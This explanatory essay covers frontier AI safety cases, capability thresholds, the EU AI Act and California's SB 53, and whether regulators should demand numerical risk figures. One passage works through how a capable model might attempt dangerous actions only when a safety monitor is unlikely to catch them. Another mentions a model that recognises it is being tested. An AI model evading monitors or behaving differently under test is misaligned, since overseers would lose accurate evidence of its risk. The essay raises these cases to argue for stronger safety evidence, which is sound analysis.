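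OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better.

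Perplexity measures a model's ability, not how often it will cause harm. It could determine when a developer must provide more evidence, but not whether that evidence is good enough. Even for that purpose it has weaknesses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

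Outsiders have limited access to the rest of the evidence too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work as embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

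### How a safety case combines evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries. A safety case argues for one main claim, such as that releasing a model will not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The main claim is supported by smaller claims, which rest on tests, proofs or expert judgements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

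The structure of a safety case shows readers where its pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attempts something dangerous in at most one of every 10,000 tasks, and that a monitor misses at most 1% of dangerous attempts in testing. If real attempts are as easy to detect as those in the tests, an attempt goes undetected in at most one task in a million. But a capable model might make attempts only when the monitor is unlikely to detect them. In the worst case, the monitor misses every attempt, and the rate of undetected attempts is one in 10,000 tasks. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the monitor works against a model that tries to evade it. According to Kumari, OpenAI described tests in October 2026 that included attempts at evasion.

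A confidence figure for the whole argument is harder to calculate. If a case needs ten claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Both figures apply to the conclusion only if the ten claims are enough to establish it, and no calculation can account for a danger that nobody thought to include.

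In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to assign such a figure to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found confidence difficult to quantify, though trying to do so could improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they proposed a Delphi process, in which a panel of language models estimates the probability of each basic claim and revises its estimates over several rounds. This makes the procedure more transparent, but the panel can still agree on a wrong number.

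In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods proposed in conventional engineering for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

### What European and Californian law require

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both regulate the most capable general-purpose models, but neither sets a maximum probability of harm:

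| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report when releasing a model |
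| Incidents | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Numerical limit on risk | None | None |

European law requires developers to reduce the risks. California's law relies more on disclosure, letting large developers design their own methods and then holding them to what they publish. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy, since regulating too early may entrench ineffective methods and waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

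SB 53 defines a catastrophe numerically, for example as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and uses "systemic" for the risks named in either.

Separately, a US federal executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a process for examining models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable but criticises the lack of published criteria. She suggests publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret, as export controls have done for encryption. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know which evidence would be enough, and the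 public cannot tell whether the government applied the same standard to every company.

### Should regulators demand a number?

A phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" can mean different things at different companies, or at the same company when a competitor is about to release a better model. Replacing the phrase with a number makes such differences visible. It also exposes weak evidence, since 3,000 successful tests can't support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. If society is to choose how much risk to accept, it needs a numerical estimate of a model's risk to compare with its limit. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee risk thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone.

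The argument against such guarantees is that a precise figure may hide the largest uncertainties. The confidence level of a statistical bound accounts only for chance variation in the test sample, not for hostile users, new tools or a model that recognises when it is being tested, any of which could raise the failure rate a thousandfold. A developer that chooses its own test queries can also improve its figure by choosing easier ones. If a regulator rewards low reported failure rates, companies will have a reason to produce them whether or not their models are safer.

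Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, adds the practical objection that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades of research. He therefore favours rough commitments that companies adopt early and revise often. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on whether companies update their commitments and resolve the questions they left open. This would produce safeguards sooner, but it gives a regulator little basis for refusing a release in the meantime.

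The objections apply most strongly to a single probability of catastrophe, which would mostly reflect the developer's judgement, and less to narrower figures. A regulator could ask for a bound on how many recorded attacks, chosen by an outside body, get past a monitor. It could also ask for a forecast of harmful answers at the planned number of uses, based on a random sample of recent queries, and compare the forecast with what happens after release. Developers whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would then have to provide stronger evidence or release their next model to fewer people.
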